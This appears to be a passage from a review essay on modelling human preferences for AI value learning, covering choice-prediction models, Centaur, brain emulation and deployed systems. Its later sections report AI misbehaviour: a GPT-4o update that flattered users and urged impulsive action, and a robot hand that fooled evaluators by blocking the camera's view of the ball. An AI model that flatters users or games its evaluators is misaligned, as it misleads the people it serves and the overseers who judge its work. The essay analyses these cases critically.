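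They relaxed the constraints one at a time. First they let the network learn a distorted version of the probabilities as well, as in prospect theory. Next they let it combine payoffs and probabilities in any way, as long as it still valued each gamble separately. Finally, they removed that condition, so an unconstrained network received both gambles and produced only a probability of choosing $A$. The table gives the share of pairs for which each model, including a mixed model they built afterwards, predicted the more popular gamble.

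| Model | Popular choice predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% |

Expected utility does surprisingly well by this measure, coming within 3.5 percentage points of a network with no built-in theory. But the measure is lenient, since a model gets the same score whether it predicts that 55% or 95% of people will choose the popular gamble. Peterson and colleagues relied mainly on squared error, which reflects that difference. By squared error, the largest improvement came from the last step, when the network no longer had to value each gamble separately.

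This result is a problem for the usual kind of reward function, which gives each gamble a fixed number. Fixed numbers can't explain someone's choices if how much they value a gamble depends on what else is on offer. It is as if the woman valued a strawberry at 2 next to a biscuit and at 1 next to a mango. The reward could instead depend on the whole menu, but a reward function that can change with every menu can explain any choice, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's pair with a perfectly rational planner. The unconstrained network avoids the problem because it doesn't assign a value to each gamble.

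The mixture of theories restores such numbers. It has two curves for the value of money, only one of which weighs losses more heavily than gains, and two for probability, only one of which exaggerates small probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and set the weight given to each curve. This predicts about as well as the unconstrained network, and people can interpret its parts. So an agent model can capture nearly all of what the unconstrained network found if it allows people to value money in more than one way. The model predicts when someone will be especially averse to losses, but not whether that aversion reflects what they want or distorts it, so an AI that has to act on the result must still choose between those interpretations.

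Peterson and colleagues also found that the older theories predicted better than most of their networks when both had only as much data as earlier experiments provided. The order reversed as the data grew, as it does under Steiner's score. The researchers suggest that psychologists' theories may be simple because psychologists had so little data.

Later critics argued that the data set was biased because, when one gamble was clearly better than the other, its participants split more evenly between the two than participants in laboratory studies did. This suggests that more of them were answering carelessly. In the clearest cases, where every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the mixture of theories ignores the value curves and predicts that a fixed share of people will choose the worse gamble.

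Careless answers matter more for inferring preferences than for predicting the next participant. If attentive people choose the better gamble 90% of the time, but 30% of all answers are guesses, the better gamble gets 78% of the choices. With $\beta = 1$, an observer who doesn't allow for guessing will infer a gap in value of 1.27 instead of 2.20. A network trained on these answers would correctly predict 78% for the next group recruited in the same way, but it would understate how much people care which gamble they get. Peterson and colleagues repeated their main findings with new participants and 1,000 further problems, but this wouldn't expose a bias that both groups shared.

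### Giving a learning program a theory to start from

In most areas of life, researchers don't have ten thousand well-designed questions to learn from. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, studied how to predict choices from less data. Their method gives a behavioural theory's prediction to a machine learning program as one of its inputs, so the program can rely on the theory where it predicts well and learn to correct its errors.

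They compared a theory of choice called BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) with two versions of cumulative prospect theory and two other theories, using 182 problems for training and 48 for testing. They measured accuracy by the equivalent number of observations, which is how many people's answers a researcher would have to average to predict equally well. With BEAST as the only behavioural input, this number was 16.75 for one subset of the data. If 70% of people choose an option, the average of 17 people's choices typically misses the true share by about 11 percentage points.

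Plonsky and colleagues recommend starting with a good descriptive theory when data are limited, since better theories are likely to lead to better final predictions. For some kinds of learning program, the theory only needs to give different predictions for problems that people treat differently, because the program can correct any inaccurate numbers.

BEAST, an unusual agent model, adds a person's best estimate of a gamble's average payout to the results of mental sampling, in which the person imagines possible outcomes in ways that reflect four behavioural tendencies. As Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019) explain in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, it doesn't use the curves that prospect theory uses to distort payoffs and probabilities. Taken literally, BEAST describes people who want money and imagine the future in a biased way, whereas prospect theory describes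 people who mind losing money more than they enjoy winning it. An AI that inferred what people want from whichever theory was predicting best would have changed its conclusion about whether people really dislike losses.

Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST beat every other model on small amounts of data but fell behind their best network on large amounts. It is still useful for generating artificial data. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) tries training models on 20,000 numerical choices labelled by BEAST before giving them real choices between lotteries described in words. These descriptions are a little closer to everyday decisions, which seldom come with exact probabilities.

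### Centaur

The models described so far each predict one kind of behaviour. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) set out to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be put into words. They built a collection called Psych-101 by transcribing 160 psychology experiments into plain text, with about 60,000 participants and more than 10 million choices. The experiments cover gambling, memory, learning and planning, among other things.

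They then created Centaur by training Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta language model that had already learned from a vast amount of text, to predict the participants' responses. They left the original model unchanged and trained only a small number of added parameters, equal to 0.15% of the total. Training took about five days on a single graphics processor.

To test Centaur, they held back a tenth of the participants and compared it with the original Llama and with specialised psychological models, including a version of prospect theory and several models of how people learn from rewards. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. They also tested it on experiments that differed from anything in Psych-101. The table converts their results into the typical probability (a geometric average) that each model gave to a participant's actual response.

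| Test | Centaur | Original Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Familiar task with a third option | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning | 19% | 15% | none |

The familiar task with a new story was a planning task in which Psych-101 participants choose a spaceship to take them to a planet and then ask an alien for treasure. The new version replaces the spaceships with magic carpets. The third option was added to a task similar to choosing between two slot machines, and the specialised model, which was built for two options, handled it badly. The last row is the hardest test because Psych-101 contains no studies of logical reasoning, and the improvement there is real but modest. Centaur also predicted behaviour in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.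 Smaller models and models without the extra training did not do this consistently.

Llama came within about one percentage point of the specialised models on new participants, despite having had no special training on these experiments. People write a great deal about what they and others choose, and a model trained on that writing evidently learns much of what psychologists have found by experiment. This somewhat supports Steiner's idea of asking a language model what people want, although these tests measured only how well it predicted what people would do.

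Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a theory, much as Fudenberg and Liang used their decision trees. In one experiment, participants chose between two products that four experts of differing reliability had rated. From the data, DeepSeek-R1, a language model designed for reasoning, generated the hypothesis that people choose the product with more positive ratings and break ties by following the most reliable expert.

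The researchers turned this suggestion into a formal model and scored it on a standard measure that combines fit with simplicity, where lower is better. The formal model scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at responses that Centaur predicted and the formal model did not. In all of these, people had followed a more reliable expert even though the other product had more positive ratings. When the researchers revised the formal model so that people could blend the two rules, its score fell to 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

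A readable model with a couple of rules matched one with 70 billion parameters. The researchers had revised the readable model after seeing its mistakes, so it still needs testing on new data. It models how people use advice and assumes that they want the better product, but the procedure didn't test that assumption.

### Does good prediction show a human-like process?

Binz and colleagues present Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that Centaur's success doesn't show that it works as people do. Binz and colleagues trained it to reproduce human responses, so its success is unsurprising. Many different mechanisms could produce the same responses, and a model may exploit regularities in an experiment's setup that have little to do with human thought. Da Pelo and colleagues call the mistake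 of inferring a shared mechanism from shared results the "ascription fallacy".

Da Pelo and colleagues support this with tests on the planning task from the spaceship experiments. They told other language models how the task works, without training them on human choices in it. These models fitted human behaviour about as well as Centaur, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had also reported that Centaur's internal activity predicted participants' brain activity, measured with scans, better than Llama's did. Da Pelo and colleagues reached high levels of agreement with brain activity using models with no task-specific training.

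This weakens the claim that Centaur's extra training made it think more like a person, at least on this task, but it doesn't count against Centaur as a predictor. Da Pelo and colleagues accept that it predicts well, and Binz and colleagues say that the model still has to be turned into a theory.

Adding physical detail would not satisfy the critics either. They cite Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1945 remark that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat". A complete copy would have the right mechanism, but it would not help anyone understand cats better. The critics want a model that matches human thinking at some chosen level between the outputs and the atoms.

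Whether Centaur shares human mechanisms matters to a value learner mainly because it affects when the predictions can be trusted. A model that reaches human answers through a different mechanism may go wrong when conditions change. Centaur's success with magic carpets is evidence that it can cope with some changes, but an AI might offer people options that differ much more from those in psychology experiments.

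### When the experimenter supplies the goal

In many of these experiments, the researchers told participants what to aim for. Participants in a slot-machine task in Psych-101 were told to choose the machines that would give them the most points, and those in Peterson's experiment could win money. Participants may also have wanted to finish quickly or please the experimenter, but the researchers had a good idea of the main reward before anyone made a choice.

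This makes the data better evidence about planners than about rewards. One of Shah and colleagues' methods requires tasks with known rewards, which laboratory experiments could supply. A researcher could learn from gambles how someone handles probabilities, and then allow for that when interpreting their choice of pension or medical treatment.

In Peterson and colleagues' study, people seemed to use different curves for the value of money even from one pair of gambles to the next. An observer who learned the woman's attitude to risk from small sums might therefore badly misjudge how she feels about an operation.

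Choices about gambles and points also reveal little about other things people care about, such as friendship, dignity or their hopes for their children. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Psych-101 leaves out experiments that can't be put into words, and that its participants come disproportionately from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. It also contains little information about individuals, such as their age or personality. Centaur might predict fairly well what a typical participant would do with a strawberry and a biscuit, but it would have no information about this particular woman.

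More data of the same kind would improve such predictions, but by Christiano's argument even a perfect version of Centaur would only imitate her choices, including the late-night biscuits. As with the 99 days of boring tasks, a model could also score well on average and still get wrong the few choices that reveal most about her goals.

Acting on people's behalf often means changing their circumstances, and none of these accuracy figures cover changes that are absent from the data. Fudenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned how shoppers respond when firms raise prices. Shoppers might be more or less willing to pay the same increase if it came from a sales tax. The existing data can't show whether they would be, so anyone who uses the model to predict the tax's effect has to assume an answer. An AI that wanted to offer the woman the strawberry-taste device would have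 the same difficulty predicting her reaction.

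## Simulating the brain: what physical detail could add and what it would cost

Psychologists' theories and language models can predict many choices without describing what happens in the brain. A physical model of the brain might help an AI in ways that better prediction of familiar choices would not. It might show which acts are mistakes, and it should keep working in conditions where agent models fail. If it were faithful enough, people could ask the simulated person what she wants.

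### Seeing how a choice comes about

Engineers distinguish between black-box knowledge of a system, which is knowing what it would do given any input, and white-box knowledge, which also includes the steps it goes through. Black-box knowledge of a person is knowledge of her whole policy. Many series of steps can produce the same policy, so white-box knowledge includes information that the policy doesn't.

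The woman with the strawberries takes biscuits late at night, and two different brains could produce this behaviour. In one, some circuits compare the two foods and favour the strawberry, but a habit moves her hand to the biscuit before the comparison has any effect. In the other, the comparison itself favours the biscuit when she is tired. Most people would call the first case a slip and the second a change of taste. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't rule out learning from this difference between the brains.

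Knowledge of the brain could also help an AI that has no model of this particular woman. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, suggest dividing human values into three layers. The oldest is the emotional systems that all mammals share: play, grief, fear, rage, seeking, lust and care. The second is human elaborations on these, such as gift-giving and storytelling, and the third is what people have added through thought and several thousand years of culture. An AI that started with this knowledge would already expect a mother to care about her child, so it could learn her values from fewer examples and make fewer harmful mistakes while learning.

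Sarma and colleagues offer this as a research agenda and don't test it. They say a key obstacle is widespread concern about whether findings in biology and psychology can be reproduced. Still, their proposal could supply the prior assumptions about rewards that inverse reinforcement learning needs. It relies only on general facts about brains, which are much easier to obtain than a simulation of a particular person's brain.

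### Conditions that nobody has observed

An agent model of the woman may fail if someone drugs her or offers her the strawberry-taste device. The laws that govern her nerve cells would not change, so a physical model should still apply.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably invent something. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there wasn't one.

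An emulation can predict behaviour under new conditions only if it includes the parts of the body that those conditions affect. Heroin acts on particular receptors in the brain, so a model without those receptors can't predict what heroin does, even if it predicts ordinary behaviour well. A physical model is therefore reliable only under some conditions too, and its designers have to guess in advance which details will matter.

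### Asking the simulated person

An emulation could also make a list of preferences unnecessary. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* describes specifying an AI's values indirectly, for example as whatever a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Christiano (2012) gave a mathematical version in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. He doesn't consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but believes it was the first precise specification of a goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions.

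With an emulation of the woman, a designer could define a goal of this general kind in a few steps:

1. Fix the starting state of her simulated brain, $s$.
2. Choose the conditions in which she will think, $c$. These might include a comfortable room, a library, people to consult and as much time as she likes.
3. Ask her to write a rule that scores possible futures, and call the rule she settles on $J(s,c)$.
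4. Tell the AI to bring about futures that score well under $J(s,c)$.

This definition doesn't mention strawberries or require anyone to find a desire in her brain. The AI might not need to run the emulation to the end. We can tell that a million-digit number is even from its last digit, and an AI might similarly work out that $J(s,c)$ would give a very low score to a future in which everyone is dead. For subtler questions, it would need a good approximation of her thinking.

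Much of this appeal comes from being able to ask her questions, but an AI can also ask the real woman. The emulation also lets the AI give her a simulated year to think, start again if the conversation goes badly, and compare her answers under different conditions.

### How far brain emulation has got

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 300 neurons. Scientists published the first map of its wiring in 1986. BAAIWorm, from 2024, is one of the most complete models that Zanichelli and colleagues review. It represents 136 of the neurons in detail and connects them to a simulated body with 96 muscles. The simulated worm reproduces the zigzag path a real worm takes when it follows a chemical gradient, but the model leaves out more than half the neurons and most of the worm's behaviour.

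No existing worm model includes neuropeptides, small molecules that carry signals between neurons, and this is a serious omission. Researchers activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the paths the wiring suggested, because some travel outside the synapses, the junctions where neurons connect.

An adult fruit fly's brain has about 140,000 neurons. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model from a map of more than 127,400 of them and their 50 million synapses. Each simulated neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The researchers fitted only one number, the strength of a synapse, which they set so that activating sugar-sensing neurons would produce a realistic response in a neuron that extends the fly's feeding tube. They then checked 164 of the model's predictions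 against experiments, mostly about which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and 91% were correct.

That is an impressive result for a model with one adjustable number, and good evidence that a wiring map contains a lot of information about behaviour. But the model has no direct electrical connections between neurons and no activity at rest. It also treats dopamine only as a signal that makes neurons more likely to fire, although dopamine and similar chemicals can change how whole circuits respond. Hungry flies often choose cooler places than well-fed ones, so what even a fly seeks depends on more than its wiring.

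In March 2026, the company Eon Systems said it had connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported that the emulation covered over 125,000 neurons and produced several behaviours. Eon's own account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), was more modest and described the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". Shiu, who holds shares in Eon, co-wrote the 2025 assessment by Zanichelli and colleagues.

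Two weeks later, other researchers showed that a neural network based on a worm's wiring could control a simulated fly's body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* presents this as a warning about using deep learning to model biology. If training can make a fly's body move properly with a worm's brain, lifelike movement is poor evidence that a model has the right brain. A video of Eon's fly therefore can't establish that it is an emulation, though the worm result doesn't show that anything is wrong with Eon's model.

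One way to meet this objection is to leave out the training. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) reports doing this with a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord. Researchers are also adding the links to the rest of the body that earlier maps omitted. A map published in June 2026 suggests that local circuits control much of a fly's behaviour, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*. If human bodies are at all similar, an emulation of the woman's brain alone might leave out something that affects what she does.

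Models of the human brain are much further from being emulations. The largest that Zanichelli and colleagues describe has 86 billion neurons, about as many as a person, and 47.8 trillion synapses. Its designers didn't have a wiring map, so they estimated how many connections run between regions from scans that divide the brain into cubes three millimetres wide. The resulting wiring doesn't match that of any real person's brain. The model's activity correlated at 0.75 with real scans across the cortex, the brain's outer layer. After further training, its predictions of how people would rate the emotional content of pictures correlated at 0.655 with their actual ratings.

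### What a human emulation would take

Researchers have imaged only one piece of human brain tissue in enough detail to see synapses on a large scale. It measured about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of a brain, and contained about 16,000 cells. When the data was released, people had fully checked the reconstructions of 104 neurons.

The table gives rough requirements for a whole brain. The storage figure comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. The other figures are their estimates for zebrafish and mouse neurons multiplied by 86 billion. This scaling ignores differences between species.

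| Requirement | One human brain | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Storage for images that show every synapse | 2–2.8 zettabytes | 0.0000014 zettabytes for the cubic millimetre |
| Cost of reconstructing the wiring | $8.6 trillion | $100 per zebrafish neuron |
| Operations per second to run in real time | $3\times10^{16}$ to $3\times10^{17}$ | $1.7\times10^{18}$ for the El Capitan supercomputer |
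| Working memory | 1.3–2.6 petabytes | 5.4 petabytes for El Capitan |

Computing power may be the smaller problem. In theory, the El Capitan supercomputer could run a fairly simple model of a human brain in real time, though moving data between its chips would probably slow it down. *CerebroSim* (2026) reports a whole-brain simulator with about 100 trillion synapses, the low end of estimates for a person. But nobody knows how much detail a faithful emulation needs. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the requirement between $10^{15}$ and $10^{30}$ operations per second, depending on the level of detail. The upper figure is more than 500 billion times what El Capitan can do.

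Speed matters if the plan is to let a simulated person think. The human-scale model with 86 billion neurons used about 14,000 graphics processors and ran between 65 and 119 times slower than real time. At that speed, a week of simulated reflection would take between 15 months and a little over two years.

The wiring map is harder to get. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Automated methods are improving quickly and have recently cut some important error rates by a factor of ten or more, so the work required should fall a great deal. A more basic difficulty is that mapping destroys the brain. Researchers preserve it after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them, so an AI helping the woman with her lunch couldn't have a wiring map of her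 brain.

The AI could use a map of someone else's brain, but it would learn about people in general rather than about her. Even in worms of the same age and sex, up to half the synaptic connections can differ from one animal to another. The AI also can't make up for a missing map by recording her neurons while she is alive. In one study, researchers could record about 100 human neurons at a time with a single probe during brain surgery, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

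Forecasts differ on how long this will take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of about a 50% chance of whole brain emulation by 2064. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives a shorter timeline. It describes a coarse model of the mouse brain, which has 70 million neurons, as feasible within five years and puts a working digital twin of the human brain twenty years away.

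### How errors grow

Even a very good emulation would start from a slightly wrong state. Whether this matters depends on how the error grows. In a chaotic system, a small error $\varepsilon_0$ grows roughly as $\varepsilon_0 e^{\lambda t}$, so it reaches a size $\Delta$ after a time

$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\varepsilon_0}.$$

If errors in a simulated brain doubled every tenth of a second, an error of one part in a billion would grow as large as the activity itself in 30 doublings, or three seconds. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten doublings, or one second.

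Brains may not be chaotic in this sense, but noisy recordings and wrong parameters can also make a model drift away from the real brain. One group trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the networks could predict a worm's neural activity for up to about 20 seconds. Each doubling of the data cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. The researchers extrapolated that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from roughly 8,400 worms.

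A value learner doesn't usually need to know which neurons will fire. Suppose researchers run an emulation of the woman 1,000 times from slightly different starting states. After a few seconds, no two runs have the same neurons firing, but she still takes the strawberry in about 900 of them. If her hand starts a centimetre too far left, she sees this and corrects it, and if she drops the strawberry, she picks it up. Many human-scale facts stay the same despite small errors because people keep adjusting what they do until they get what they want.

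Small disturbances can change other facts about what she does. If she has no real preference between two strawberries, a tiny disturbance may decide which one she takes. A delay of a few seconds may determine whether she meets someone in the street who changes her life. The real woman could easily have gone either way, so an emulation that gets these cases wrong isn't necessarily a bad one. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly suggest tolerating any deviation in neural activity smaller than the brain's own "noise floor", which is how much that activity varies when scientists repeat the same experiment.

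So the emulation gives a probability for her next snack, much as an agent model does. With 1,000 runs, that probability would typically be accurate to within about one percentage point, assuming the emulation is otherwise perfect. Watching the real woman for 100 afternoons gives the same figure to within about three points. The emulation's main advantage is in situations she has never been in.

Those are also the situations where errors in the model matter most. Averaging over many runs removes the effect of random errors in the starting state, but if the emulation misrepresents what tiredness does to the brain, all 1,000 runs will share the mistake. Such mistakes can be hard to find because different settings of a brain model's parameters can produce similar activity. Zanichelli and colleagues raise this problem in discussing a model of 4.2 million neurons in a rat's cortex. Matching the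 recordings didn't show that the model had the right mechanisms or that it would predict anything new. This ambiguity resembles the one between planners and rewards, though experiments that switch particular neurons on or off can reduce it.

### Which states count as wanting?

Suppose researchers overcome all of this and have a perfect emulation of the woman. They can follow every step from the sight of the plate to the movement of her hand, but none of the parts has a label.

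Researchers might find two modules in the brain, one for beliefs and one for preferences, that both receive information from the senses and feed into a third that selects actions. But if the first two have the same connections, the wiring diagram doesn't show which is which. The researchers could also call almost the whole brain the action selector, and treat "beliefs" and "preferences" as two wires that pass information into it. That description is simpler than a sensible one because it doesn't have to specify where one module ends and the next begins. So although simplicity is a good guide to which mechanism produces some behaviour, it doesn't reliably show what the parts of the mechanism mean.

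Further assumptions can rule out the silly labels. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs when new information arrives, and a red face and shouting usually mean anger. Like the normative assumptions needed to interpret behaviour, these come from what people already believe about minds, not from physics. A handful of them might be enough for an AI to work out the rest if the brain separates beliefs, wants and biases fairly cleanly, but even a long list might not be enough if the three are thoroughly mixed together. If Dennett is right about beliefs and desires, there may be no part of the brain that holds her preferences.

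There is some reason to hope that an AI would represent something like goals, because doing so can make its description of behaviour more compact. When hockey teams change ends after the first period, for example, the players start attacking in the opposite direction. An observer who describes their aims separately from their skills has to update only the aims. However, the most compact way to divide up a description of a brain may not separate what someone wants from the mistakes she makes.

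In the case of the late-night biscuits, the emulation might reveal a habit that overrides the woman's comparison of the two foods. But an observer could call the habit a mistake only by assuming that the comparison represents what she really wants. Someone else might say that the habit reflects what she wants and the comparison just repeats what she has read about sugar. The physical evidence doesn't show which one an AI should follow.

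Asking the simulated woman avoids this problem, but somebody still has to choose the conditions $c$. She might reject the biscuits after a week of reading about nutrition but defend them after a week with friends who love late suppers. As with the real woman, a designer has to decide which reflection to trust. The choice matters more the longer she thinks, because after a thousand simulated years in a comfortable room she might hold views that the woman in the kitchen would find appalling.

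### The simulated person may be a person

An emulation reproduces the internal causes of someone's behaviour, not just the behaviour. If having a mind depends on those causes and not on what the brain is made of, an emulation of the woman would have a mind too. It would remember her childhood, and could enjoy a simulated strawberry and suffer from a simulated toothache.

In that case, much of what makes emulation useful would be morally wrong, or at least need a very good justification. Running her 1,000 times to estimate a probability would create 1,000 people and, if the researchers then deleted them, end 1,000 lives. To learn how she would respond to bereavement or addiction, an AI would have to put someone through it. The real woman might consent to all this, and each copy would remember having consented, but a copy facing the toothache could reasonably change its mind.

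Some philosophers hold that consciousness requires a living body, and on their view the emulation feels nothing. A designer who relies on this has to be confident about one of the least settled questions in philosophy. The risk that the emulation does feel something also rises with its quality. A crude model that only predicts which food she takes gives little reason for concern. An emulation that can spend a year in a library weighing up what matters in life has the judgement an AI could best use, but it is also the hardest to treat as a mere calculation.

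Researchers could reduce the risk by modelling no more of a person than a question requires, keeping any detailed emulation in pleasant conditions, and storing it instead of deleting it. But a very capable AI might build detailed models of people as part of its ordinary planning, even if nobody decided that it should. Its designers would then need a way to tell when a model was detailed enough to matter morally, and no agreed test exists.

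## Deployed systems: the models of people already in use

Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and social media feeds that depend on very simple models of what people want, so some of the effects of such models are now visible.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model learns from raters' comparisons between answers. If it gives answers A and B the rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, developers usually assume that

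$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(r_B - r_A)},$$

which is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta = 1$. Suppose the woman with the strawberries asks a chatbot about her plan to sell them by post. Answer A calls the plan brilliant, while answer B warns that the fruit will arrive mouldy. If the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.8, it predicts that raters will prefer A with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.4})$, or 60%.

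Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the raters' choices as closely as possible, then train the chatbot to write answers that score highly. This training can exaggerate a small difference in the raters' preferences. Four raters in ten preferred the warning, but a chatbot that only maximised its score would praise the plan every time.

The formula assumes that raters are consistent. If they prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to a third answer C 60% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 69% of the time. But most raters might prefer A to B for its warmth, B to C for its brevity and C to A for its accuracy, in which case no set of rewards would fit all three preferences.

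A single reward model also treats all raters as one person. If half of them choose praise 90% of the time and the other half choose the warning 90% of the time, the two answers get equal rewards, although no rater is indifferent between them. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* acknowledges a related problem, that one default personality can't suit all of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users.

The formula also assumes that raters know what they are choosing between. Someone who has never posted fruit may prefer the praise because she thinks it is accurate. The reward model then learns to favour praise, even though she was trying to reward accuracy. Developers use the formula largely because it is simple and easy to fit, so the success of chatbots trained with it is only weak evidence that people judge answers as it assumes.

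### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

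OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also says user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

The new signal made it less safe to assume that people's immediate approval shows what is good for them. If a chatbot encourages the woman to give up her job and post strawberries, she may press thumbs-up within seconds and not find out about the mould for months. In its first statement, quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Predicting more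 accurately who would press which button wouldn't have corrected this, and might have made it worse, because the system could have found the most agreeable answer more reliably.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI tested it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. But the test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers and how much people used the model, so it relied on evidence similar to the new training signal. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. The company released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since committed to letting such judgements block a release even when the measurements look good.

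The case doesn't establish that the thumbs signal caused the flattery. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI initially assessed that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause it. Because the company withdrew the whole update, the rollback couldn't show which change was responsible. To find out whether a bad model of people was the cause, researchers would have to train the same chatbot twice on the same feedback, changing only the assumption about what a thumbs-up means.

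### Modelling what the rater believes

Lang and Forré propose a way to interpret feedback from people who are wrong about what an AI did. They describe the AI's behaviour by features, such as "grasps the ball", and assume that each feature $\omega$ has a reward $R(\omega)$ for the evaluator. The true value of the behaviour depends on how strongly each feature is actually present, $\lambda(\omega)$. The evaluator's feedback depends on how strongly she believes it is present, $\epsilon(\omega)$:

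$$\text{value} = \sum_\omega \lambda(\omega)R(\omega), \qquad \text{feedback} = \sum_\omega \epsilon(\omega)R(\omega).$$

One robot hand fooled its judges by moving between the camera and the ball. An evaluator watching from the front believes the hand has grasped the ball and gives it a score of 1. Ordinary training would reward the robot for putting its hand in front of the ball. If designers know what the evaluator believes, they can instead infer that grasping is worth 1 to her.

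The designers still don't know what she thinks of a hand in front of the ball, because she has never believed that she was looking at one. Her feedback fits any reward for that feature, including a very high one. They could remove this ambiguity by showing her the same behaviour from the side. If she now sees that the hand isn't touching the ball and gives a score of 0, they know both rewards. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears when the evaluator's beliefs about everything she is shown cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

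Designers don't have a list of the features a person thinks in, so Lang and Forré look for a model that can stand in for hers. Its features can differ from hers. For example, if "holds the ball" is one idea to her, the model could represent it as a sum of "fingers touch the ball" and "ball moves with the hand". The model must be able to express every set of values and feedback that her own features allow. A larger set of features is more likely to manage this, but designers then need more varied feedback to work out all the rewards. This is a drawback of adding detail to a model of a person, separate from any extra computation the detail requires.

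Lang and Forré suggest building the replacement from large pretrained models, such as language models. Other researchers have translated the internal activity of language models into features that people can interpret, and a similar method might supply features close to the evaluator's own. The proposal is still theoretical. The main results assume that designers know what the evaluator believes about each thing she sees, and that she can give it an exact numerical score.

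The method would help with some kinds of flattery but not others. If the woman approves of the praise because she mistakes it for an honest assessment, designers can use a model of her beliefs to infer that she values honesty. If she knows it is flattery and enjoys it, she has no mistaken belief to account for, and designers still have to decide whether the chatbot should serve that enjoyment.

### What people click and what they say they want

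Recommender systems constantly have to decide what people want, and many do so by counting clicks. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with a tweet, including replying to it and staying on it for at least two minutes. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with this ranking than when tweets appeared in chronological order.

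Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, tested whether people wanted the tweets that Twitter's algorithm showed them. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. For each person, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

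Users rated the algorithm's choices only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest tweets, and rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. The tweets that the algorithm chose were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations and more hostile to the reader's political opponents by 0.24. The assumption that engagement shows preference may not explain all of these differences, because the two sets of tweets also differ in other ways, such as how recent they are. But the study shows that a system can be good at predicting and increasing engagement without giving people much more of what they say they want.

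A perfect physical model of each user would predict engagement even better, including exactly which insult would keep someone reading for two minutes. If the platform still ranked by engagement, it would use the extra accuracy to find that insult.

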